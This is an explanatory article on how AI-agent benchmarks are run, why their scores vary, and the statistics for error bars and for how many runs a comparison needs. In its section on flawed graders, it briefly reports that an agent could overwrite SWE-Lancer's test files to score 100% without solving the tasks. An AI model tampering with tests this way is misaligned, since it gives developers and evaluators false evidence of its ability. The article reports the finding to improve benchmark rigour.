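# Reproducible capability tests for AI agents and how their results change development

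## What an agent capability test consists of and what reproducing it means

An agent capability test gives an AI system a task, tools and an environment to use them in, and then grades what the system achieves. The task may be to fix a bug in a real program, change a customer's flight booking or configure a server. Developers use the scores to decide what to fix in an agent, which version to keep and whether to release it. Buyers and researchers use them to compare products. All of them assume that someone else, or the same people a month later, could rerun the test and get roughly the same score.

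Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe a case in which they could not check that assumption. A paper and a blog post reported scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both documents and the benchmark's code repository and still did not know which score to cite. One team had run the model in the official agent loop, the control program that lets a model act step by step, and the other had used a custom loop. Someone had since moved the version label on the official loop, which made its exact version hard to recover. Moghadasi and Ghaderi fault neither team. They then audited twelve benchmark papers, and the eight on agents averaged 0.38 on a disclosure scale from 0 to 1.

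### One task, from instructions to grade

One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1), because the code read a variable before giving it a value. SymPy's developers fixed the bug long ago, so the test environment holds the library as it was before the fix, in a container, a sealed and copyable package of files and software. In other tests the environment may include databases, websites or simulated users. The agent receives the text of the bug report and access to the code.

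A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, sometimes called the agent harness, turns that text into actions. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A simple coding scaffold might offer a command line, a file editor and a way to submit. The model writes a command that searches the library for kernS, the scaffold runs the command in the container, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. The model then opens the file, edits it and perhaps tries the crashing example again. This continues until the model submits or a stopping rule, such as a 50-step limit, ends the attempt. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, so a test of an agent always measures the two working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

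The next part is the grader, the code, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the grader is code that runs two sets of tests the agent never saw. The tests in the first set failed before the SymPy developers' own fix and passed after it. For this task, they check that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1) for the input in the bug report. The tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, and they catch an edit that stops the crash but breaks something else. The agent's edit must pass both sets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

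The evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, records what happens, calls the grader and adds up the scores. Its name is easily confused with "agent harness". In one experiment in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the model was GPT-5.5, the scaffold was terminus-2, and the evaluation harness was a separate program, Harbor.

One attempt at one task is a trial, and one pass through the whole set of tasks is a run. The transcript (also called a trajectory or trace) is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. What the agent says in the transcript can differ from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the database may or may not contain a reservation. If transcripts and outcomes are saved, a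 tester can re-grade them, often with a newer grader, without rerunning the agent.

### The main benchmarks and how they count success

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team selected the 500 tasks after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 candidates for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

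Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution that shows the task is possible.

The third benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. A second language model plays the customer, while the agent must follow the company's policy and use tools to look up and change records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades a conversation by comparing the final database with the state it should have reached. The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders (*CAST*, 2026). A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

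Agents do not behave identically on every trial, so there are several ways to turn trials into a score. The commonest is pass@1, the average probability that the agent solves a task in one trial. Two others ask about k trials at the same task: pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all of them do. Both are averages over tasks. If a tester runs n trials at a task and c succeed, the usual estimates for that task are

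$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Which measure to use depends on the application. A programmer who can check several proposed fixes needs only one good one, but an airline needs its agent to handle every refund correctly.

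Agents with the same pass@1 score can also differ greatly in consistency. If one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time, both score 50% on pass@1. On pass^8, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 0.4%.

### Three aims of reproduction

In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) surveyed definitions of reproducibility across the sciences and found no agreement. He separates the raw outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome and the interpretation of the analysis. This suggests that someone reproducing an agent test might want to get the same transcript, the same score or the same conclusion.

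Reproducing a transcript means getting identical messages and tool calls, which is what a developer wants when hunting for a bug. Test designers can make the environment repeatable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a benchmark with ten websites that start from a fixed state, so the same actions always lead to the same pages and the same verdict. But the actions come from a model, which normally picks its words with some randomness and may run on a provider's servers that change from week to week. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues note in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) that even setting the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not guarantee identical output. In a long trial, one different word near the start can lead the agent to a different file, edit and outcome.

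Most comparisons only require obtaining the same score within a stated uncertainty. The Association for Computing Machinery defines replicability similarly, as a different team using the same setup to obtain the measurement "with stated precision" (quoted in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*). Without a stated precision, nobody can tell whether 72% and 75% are the same result.

A claim about capability in general needs more than a matching score. If one agent is better than another at repairing Python programs, a laboratory that writes its own tasks and its own grader should reach the same conclusion, even if both agents score 20 points lower on the new test. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* uses the term inferential reproducibility for reaching the same conclusion, potentially with different tools and methods. Gundersen might call some of these cases "corroboration", his word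 for gathering new evidence, because he reserves "reproducibility" for repeating an experiment. Disagreement is harder to interpret here, because the two tests may measure different skills.

Interpreting a difference between two scores requires knowing whether the test configuration changed. The test configuration is the exact set of versions and settings of the model, scaffold, environment, tasks, grader and hardware that produced a score. A change to any part of the configuration is a version change, while run-to-run variation is the difference between scores from an unchanged configuration. Metrologists, who study measurement, make a similar distinction in one of the definitions Gundersen lists, where repeatability keeps the conditions the same and reproducibility changes them.

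Version changes are easy to miss because the benchmark's name stays the same. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports results for the 484 of 500 tasks it could validate on its own machines, and notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point to less visible changes. A container's maintainer can attach an old label to new contents, and a model's provider can direct an old model name to a new model. The effects can be large. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. The maintainers of SWE-bench now run a separate "Bash Only" comparison of models because their full leaderboard mixes very different agent systems.

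### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

A reproducible test gives the same result each time it is run, but it may not be valid, meaning that the result may not measure what it should. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user of the scikit-learn library complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the repaired function to show a deprecation warning with a particular wording, which the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion that the agent could not see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. A sensible repair would fail this test every time, on any computer, so repeating the run would never reveal the problem.

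Graders can be wrong in the agent's favour just as consistently. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how an agent could replace the test files in SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, and score 100% without doing any of the work.

Reviewers excluded tasks like the scikit-learn one from SWE-bench Verified when they spotted them, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The share would be lower for the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that gave the model trouble. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. It has stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and advises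 other developers to do the same. The benchmark is still a good example of how a test works, but a higher score on it no longer shows that an agent has become better at programming.

### Earlier findings, 2017 to 2024

Researchers met many of these problems before language-model agents existed, in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, often in a simulated world. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. They split the results into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) observes that every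 paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own.

They also compared three published implementations of one training algorithm, with the same main settings. On the same robot, the average final rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. In the terms used above, the seeds produced run-to-run variation and the different code amounted to a version change. The parallel with today's agents is imperfect because Henderson and colleagues retrained the network each time, whereas a tester of a language-model agent usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the variation arises during the test.

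The following scores come from agents from 2023 and 2024 and don't measure current ones. *WebArena* (2023) presented a reproducible environment with 812 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, which any laboratory could host in containers. Kapoor and colleagues later found that its copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post. If a tester ran the posting tasks one after another, later ones could fail just because of this limit, so the score depended on the order of the tasks. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks for an agent named STeP. STeP's developers had also left out eight tasks for unclear reasons, and their logs listed some failures as successes.

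The same researchers reran several agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The LDB scaffold debugs the model's code, the LATS scaffold searches through alternative solutions, and the Reflexion scaffold has the model reflect on its errors.

| System | Published score | Mean of five reruns | Range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, as published with LDB | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |
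| LDB, debugging Reflexion's code | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |

In the published figures, the LDB system scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 alone, but in the reruns GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher. Some of the agents' developers had changed the set of problems, and LATS's developers had checked some solutions against only part of the tests. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of this to the benchmarks' lack of a standard evaluation script suited to agents and to the cost of repeated runs.

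Later repairs include WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks, version-controlled data, and graders that always return the same verdict on the same evidence, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

### From a score to a release

A developer cannot tell from a score alone what to fix, so they first read the transcripts of failed trials to find out whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that an apparent gap in ability may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness. If the agent is at fault, the developer might change a prompt, a tool or the model, then test again. The retest should include a regression test, which repeats tasks the agent could already do to detect losses, and held-out tasks, which the people or programs improving the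 agent have not used. The results help the developer decide whether to release the new version, hold it back or return to the old one.

Scoring errors carry through all of these steps. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold. The two scores do not show how much each change contributed. But a team that trusted the 42% could have spent weeks trying to improve the model's scientific skills when much of the problem was in the test and the scaffold.

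Chance can mislead a team in the same way. In the Terminal-Bench experiment with GPT-5.5, AI research agents did the tuning on a set of 36 tasks, of which the starting version solved 21. If the result of one task changes by chance, that score moves by 2.8 percentage points. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will therefore keep some that do nothing or do harm, and will build later changes on them. The developer may also discard a useful change after an unlucky run or, after a lucky one, release a version that has become worse.

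## How to calculate the uncertainty of a score and the number of runs needed

A developer who knows how much a score varies by chance can tell which changes to ignore. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then one trial has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variance is largest, 0.25, when the agent solves the task half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. Averaging m independent trials divides the variance by m.

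A benchmark has N tasks, each with its own success probability pᵢ, and a run's score is the average of N results. If the trials do not influence one another, their variances add up, and dividing the total score by N divides its variance by N². The average of m runs therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{mN^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mN},$$

where σ_w², the within-task variance, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. The square root of Var(score) is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's long-run average on these tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a tester repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the long-run average.

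### Why the binomial formula gives a larger figure

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a coding agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its mean score was 34.4%, and the ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Someone with only one run might use the binomial formula, which assumes that every task has the same 34.4% chance of success:

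$$\sqrt{\frac{0.344\times0.656}{500}}\approx 2.1\text{ points}.$$

This is larger than 1.5 because the tasks differ in difficulty. The variance in the binomial formula has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2,$$

where p̄ is the mean success probability and σ_b², the between-task variance, is the variance of the pᵢ. Here the left side is 0.226. A run-to-run standard deviation of 0.015 implies that σ_w² is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.113, so differences between tasks account for the other half. In an extreme case, an agent might always solve 34.4% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its score would then be the same in every run, but the binomial formula would still give 2.1 points.

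Other results from the same ten runs confirm that the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 88% of them at least once in five trials and 0.5% of them all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

The half-and-half split may be fairly common. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the success probabilities in many evaluations fit a U-shaped distribution, with most tasks close to 0% or 100%. For this distribution (a beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄), σ_w² is exactly half the binomial variance, which would give 1.5 points here. Some agents vary less within tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, never solved 83 of them and always solved 10.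 For a session of 512 trials, the binomial formula gave a standard error of 1.75 points, but the variation within tasks gave 1.01.

Ten runs are also too few to pin down a standard deviation. If scores are roughly normal, a measured value of 1.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7. Wang recommends using the results on individual tasks instead. The tester calculates the sample variance of the trials at each task, sᵢ², and combines them:

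$$SE=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i^2}{m_i}},$$

where mᵢ is the number of trials at task i. In Wang's simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs, an estimate of the variance based on the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as one based on the tasks.

*RecurSciBench* (2026) uses this formula for agents that try to improve themselves at scientific research. One agent scored 0.5053 at the start (standard error 0.0058), and one of its evolved versions scored 0.5090 (standard error 0.0035). The gain of 0.0037 has a standard error of about 0.0068, so chance could easily explain it.

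### Performance on these tasks or on new ones

So far the tasks have been fixed, and only the agent's behaviour has varied. That is appropriate for comparing two agents on SWE-bench Verified as it stands, or for running a regression test to check whether a prompt edit broke something. A company that wants to predict how an agent will handle next month's bug reports also faces uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because the benchmark's tasks could have been easier or harder.

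The usual treatment of this problem goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, adapted standard methods from other sciences to language-model tests, and recommended that developers report standard errors, compare models task by task and calculate in advance how many tasks they need. He assumed that the tasks are a random sample from a large unseen population of similar tasks. The variance then becomes

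$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mN}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. For the agent that scored 34.4%, the 95% intervals would be:

| Runs | Margin on these 500 tasks | Margin for new, similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 4 | ±1.5 points | ±3.3 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.9 points |

With one run, the binomial formula gives the correct margin for new tasks, 1.96 × 2.1 ≈ 4.2 points. This margin is too large only as a measure of run-to-run variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

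Treating ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent trials is a mistake. It gives a margin of ±1.3 points, which is too wide for the fixed set and much too narrow for new tasks. Miller warns against this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, makes the mistake in one formula but separates the two variances correctly elsewhere.

Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench for basing their confidence intervals only on repeated runs, since most readers care about an agent's ability and not about 89 particular tasks. The criticism is fair for claims about ability, but the wider interval treats the tasks as a random sample, which they are not. Those in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, so even ±4.2 points is probably too narrow for a claim about programming in general.

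### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent beats the old one on a fixed set of tasks. Each version gets m runs, and the scores of single runs have standard deviation s. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of s√(2/m). A two-sided test at the 5% level counts the difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84)s√(2/m) and solving for m gives

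$$m=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{d^2}.$$

With s = 1.5 points and d = 2 points, m is 8.8, so each version needs about 9 runs. With d = 3 points, m is 3.9, so each needs about 4. Detecting a one-point difference would take 36 runs per version. If the developer runs each version only once, the scores of two equally good versions will differ by two points or more about a third of the time.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that both versions have the same standard deviation and that the scores are roughly normal. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 groups of ten runs for normality and found a significant departure in one, though a test on ten runs can detect only large departures. The formula also treats s as known. If the developer estimates s from the same few overall scores, a t-test needs one or two more runs per version. A developer with no repeated runs can use the binomial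 figure as a cautious guess for s. At 2.1 points, detecting a two-point difference would take 18 runs per version. The calculation covers one comparison planned in advance, so a developer who tries many versions and keeps the best needs stronger evidence.

For a claim about new tasks, Miller calculates the number of tasks:

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/m+\sigma_B^2/m\right)}{d^2}.$$

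Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-task variances of agents A and B, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their success probabilities. In his example, ω² is 1/9 and each agent behaves the same way on every trial of a task, but detecting a three-point difference still takes 969 tasks. In another example, with 198 tasks and within-task variances of 1/6, raising the number of trials per task from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited trials would reduce it only to about 6.6.

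### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents usually find many of the same tasks hard. If a benchmark happens to contain a lot of hard tasks, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each task first and then averaging. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}-\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{N},$$

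where the covariance measures how far the two agents' success probabilities rise and fall together.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 500 tasks once. Both solve 145 tasks, A alone solves another 45, and B alone solves another 30. A's score is 38% and B's is 35%. An unpaired test gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the difference, so the lead is only one standard error. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the tasks on which the agents differ:

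$$\chi^2=\frac{(|45-30|-1)^2}{45+30}\approx2.6.$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the unpaired test. The result is still not significant, but the same data now provide stronger evidence.

Pairing works best with repeated trials. For models that solve half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many trials alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing cannot reduce the number of runs that the fixed-set formula gives, because that formula already leaves out the differences between tasks. The two agents' trials are independent, so their remaining variation does not cancel.

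Some testers try to remove this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. This doesn't make agents deterministic, and it can increase the uncertainty about new tasks. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The tester also measures a different configuration from the one users will run.

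### Related tasks and small suites

Tasks often come in groups, such as several bugs from one software project. If an agent copes badly with a project's unusual layout, it may fail many of that project's tasks together, so twenty such tasks provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring them:

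$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\bar x)\Bigr)^2},$$

where xᵢ is the agent's score on task i, x̄ is the overall mean and c runs over the groups. In DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the simple formula. Anthropic warns that ignoring such groups can lead researchers to detect differences that do not exist. The correction itself becomes unreliable with few groups, and 12 projects are few.

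On a fixed set of tasks, this grouping does not matter, but shared faults during a run do. A slow server could make dozens of trials fail at once, and the run scores would then vary more than the within-task formula predicts. Comparing the observed variation between runs with the formula's prediction is a simple check for such faults. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, two sessions of the same agent solved 103 and 97 of 512 trials. The difference of 1.2 points is within the expected standard error of 1.4, so there is no sign of a shared fault.

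The 1.96 in a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. This works poorly with few tasks, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%. An agent that solves all 20 tasks in a suite would get an interval from 100% to 100%, as if its next failure were impossible. If it solved 19, the interval would run from 85% to 105%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated datasets with 3 to 100 tasks. With few tasks, only Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The Wilson interval is

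$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}},$$

where p̂ is the share of tasks solved in one run and z is 1.96. For 19 of 20 it gives 76% to 99%, and for 20 of 20 it gives 84% to 100%. Miller considers the normal approximation good enough for tests with many questions, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* accepts it for thousands of examples. But many agent benchmarks are small, and with 20 or 50 tasks the Wilson interval is the safer choice.

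### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The formulas given earlier for pass@k and pass^k count the ways to choose k trials from all the trials run on a task. For example, an agent might attempt three tasks five times each and succeed 5, 2 and 0 times. For the second task, there are ten ways to choose two trials. Three of these pairs contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1. The first task scores 1 on both measures and the third scores 0. Averaged over the three tasks, pass@2 is 56.7% and pass^2 is 36.7%, while pass@1 is 46.7%.

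Calculating pass@k and pass^k directly from an estimated success probability makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average, because it ignores the error in the estimate. For the second task, an estimate of 2/5 gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for pass@2 and 0.4² = 0.16 for pass^2.

The run-to-run variance σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals pass@1 minus pass^2, so readers can calculate it from a report that includes both. In the example, it is 0.467 − 0.367 = 0.1.

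### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single-trial results that comes from differences between tasks:

$$ICC=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if every task always gives the same result and 0 if all tasks have the same success probability. For the agent that scored 34.4%, it is about 0.5. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, results varied more between trials than between scenarios on all nine metrics.

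ICC estimates from few trials tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate σ_b² from the average result on each task, which still contains some chance variation. Wang corrects for this by subtracting σ_w²/m.

They also argue that a developer should trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. That rule would reject some real gains. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so its ICC is 1. A new version still always solves the first half and solves each of the others 40% of the time. Its score rises from 50% to 70%, but its ICC falls to 0.43. The standard error of the difference is a better guide to whether an improvement is real, though the ICC is useful for planning how many trials to run.

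The meaning of an ICC also depends on which differences it measures. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), it is the share of variance that comes from differences between agent configurations on the same task, so a high value means that a single run separates the configurations well.

### More tasks or more trials

If a tester can run B trials in total, then mN = B, and the variance for new tasks becomes σ_b²/N + σ_w²/B. Only the first term depends on how the tester divides the trials, so the variance is lowest when the tester runs as many different tasks as possible, once each. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 trials and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Repeating tasks becomes the best use of money once the tester has run out of new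 ones, or if writing a new task costs much more than rerunning an old one.

For a fixed set of tasks, however, leaving some out adds uncertainty about them, while running each task only once leaves the tester unable to measure σ_w². *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. In its example, the tester wants the average of five runs on each of 880 tasks, or 4,400 results, but the budget allows only 1,100. The tester runs every task once and then repeats 220 tasks chosen at random. The number of disagreements between the first and second runs limits how much the unseen results could change the score. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

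How many tasks a tester can safely leave out depends on the benchmark and on how close the agents' scores are. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results with fewer tasks to see when comparisons stayed reliable. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to decide which agent was better by any margin, compared with 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved.

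### Separating the effects of model, scaffold and task

Newer methods extend the split between tasks and trials to other parts of the test configuration. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to analyse 22 agent benchmarks. They ask how reliably a leaderboard would rank the underlying models if someone repeated it with other tasks and scaffolds. For N tasks and S scaffolds, the reliability is

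$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MT}^2/N+\sigma_{MS}^2/S+\sigma_e^2/(NS)}.$$

The variance σ_M² reflects lasting differences between models. The next two terms arise because some models do unusually well on certain tasks (σ_MT²) or with certain scaffolds (σ_MS²), and σ_e² is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the σ_MT² and σ_e² terms but leaves σ_MS²/S unchanged.

On nine of the benchmarks, the reliability for ranking complete agents, each with a fixed model and scaffold, was between 0.94 and 0.99, but for ranking the models alone it was between 0.15 and 0.84. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

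These estimates rest on little data about scaffolds, since each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three. The leaderboards also rarely repeated the same task with the same model and scaffold, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate run-to-run variation from the other effects in σ_e². A developer can avoid that problem with a small pilot study that repeats trials and varies the parts of the setup likely to change in use. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends such a pilot before choosing how many items and repeats to run. In its applications, the choice of judge model was most often the largest source of variance, and further repeats mattered much less.

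## Experiments that repeat the same test without changes

The formulas in the previous section use a measured amount of variation, which testers get by running the same tasks repeatedly with the same configuration. How much the score varies depends on which parts of the test can change between runs. If ordinary test code does the grading, the variation comes mainly from the agent. In other benchmarks, a simulated customer or a language model used as the grader also varies.

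### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

The agent that averaged 34.4% in the previous section was one of twelve configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and collected 60,000 transcripts. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in programming; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. The researchers wrote one scaffold, the minimal nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have trained with it. The other scaffold, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview did train with it. The temperature was either zero or the developers' recommended setting, which was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

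| Model | Scaffold | Mean ± standard deviation, recommended temperature | Mean ± standard deviation, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
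| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who compared the lowest run with the highest would see a five-point improvement although nothing had changed.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores repeatable. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairs and rose in the other four, though ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores more variable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 scored about the same as before. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may get a score that varies just as much and is far below what users would see.

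Because results vary between runs, retrying also raises the chance of solving a task. Devstral-2 with nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from retries, 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, came from Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to give the same answer every time. The gap between the best and worst cases, pass@5 and pass^5, was 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, although the paper's introduction gives that gap as 24.9 points.

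Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of transcripts token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. At both temperatures, the transcripts diverged within the first 1% of their length.

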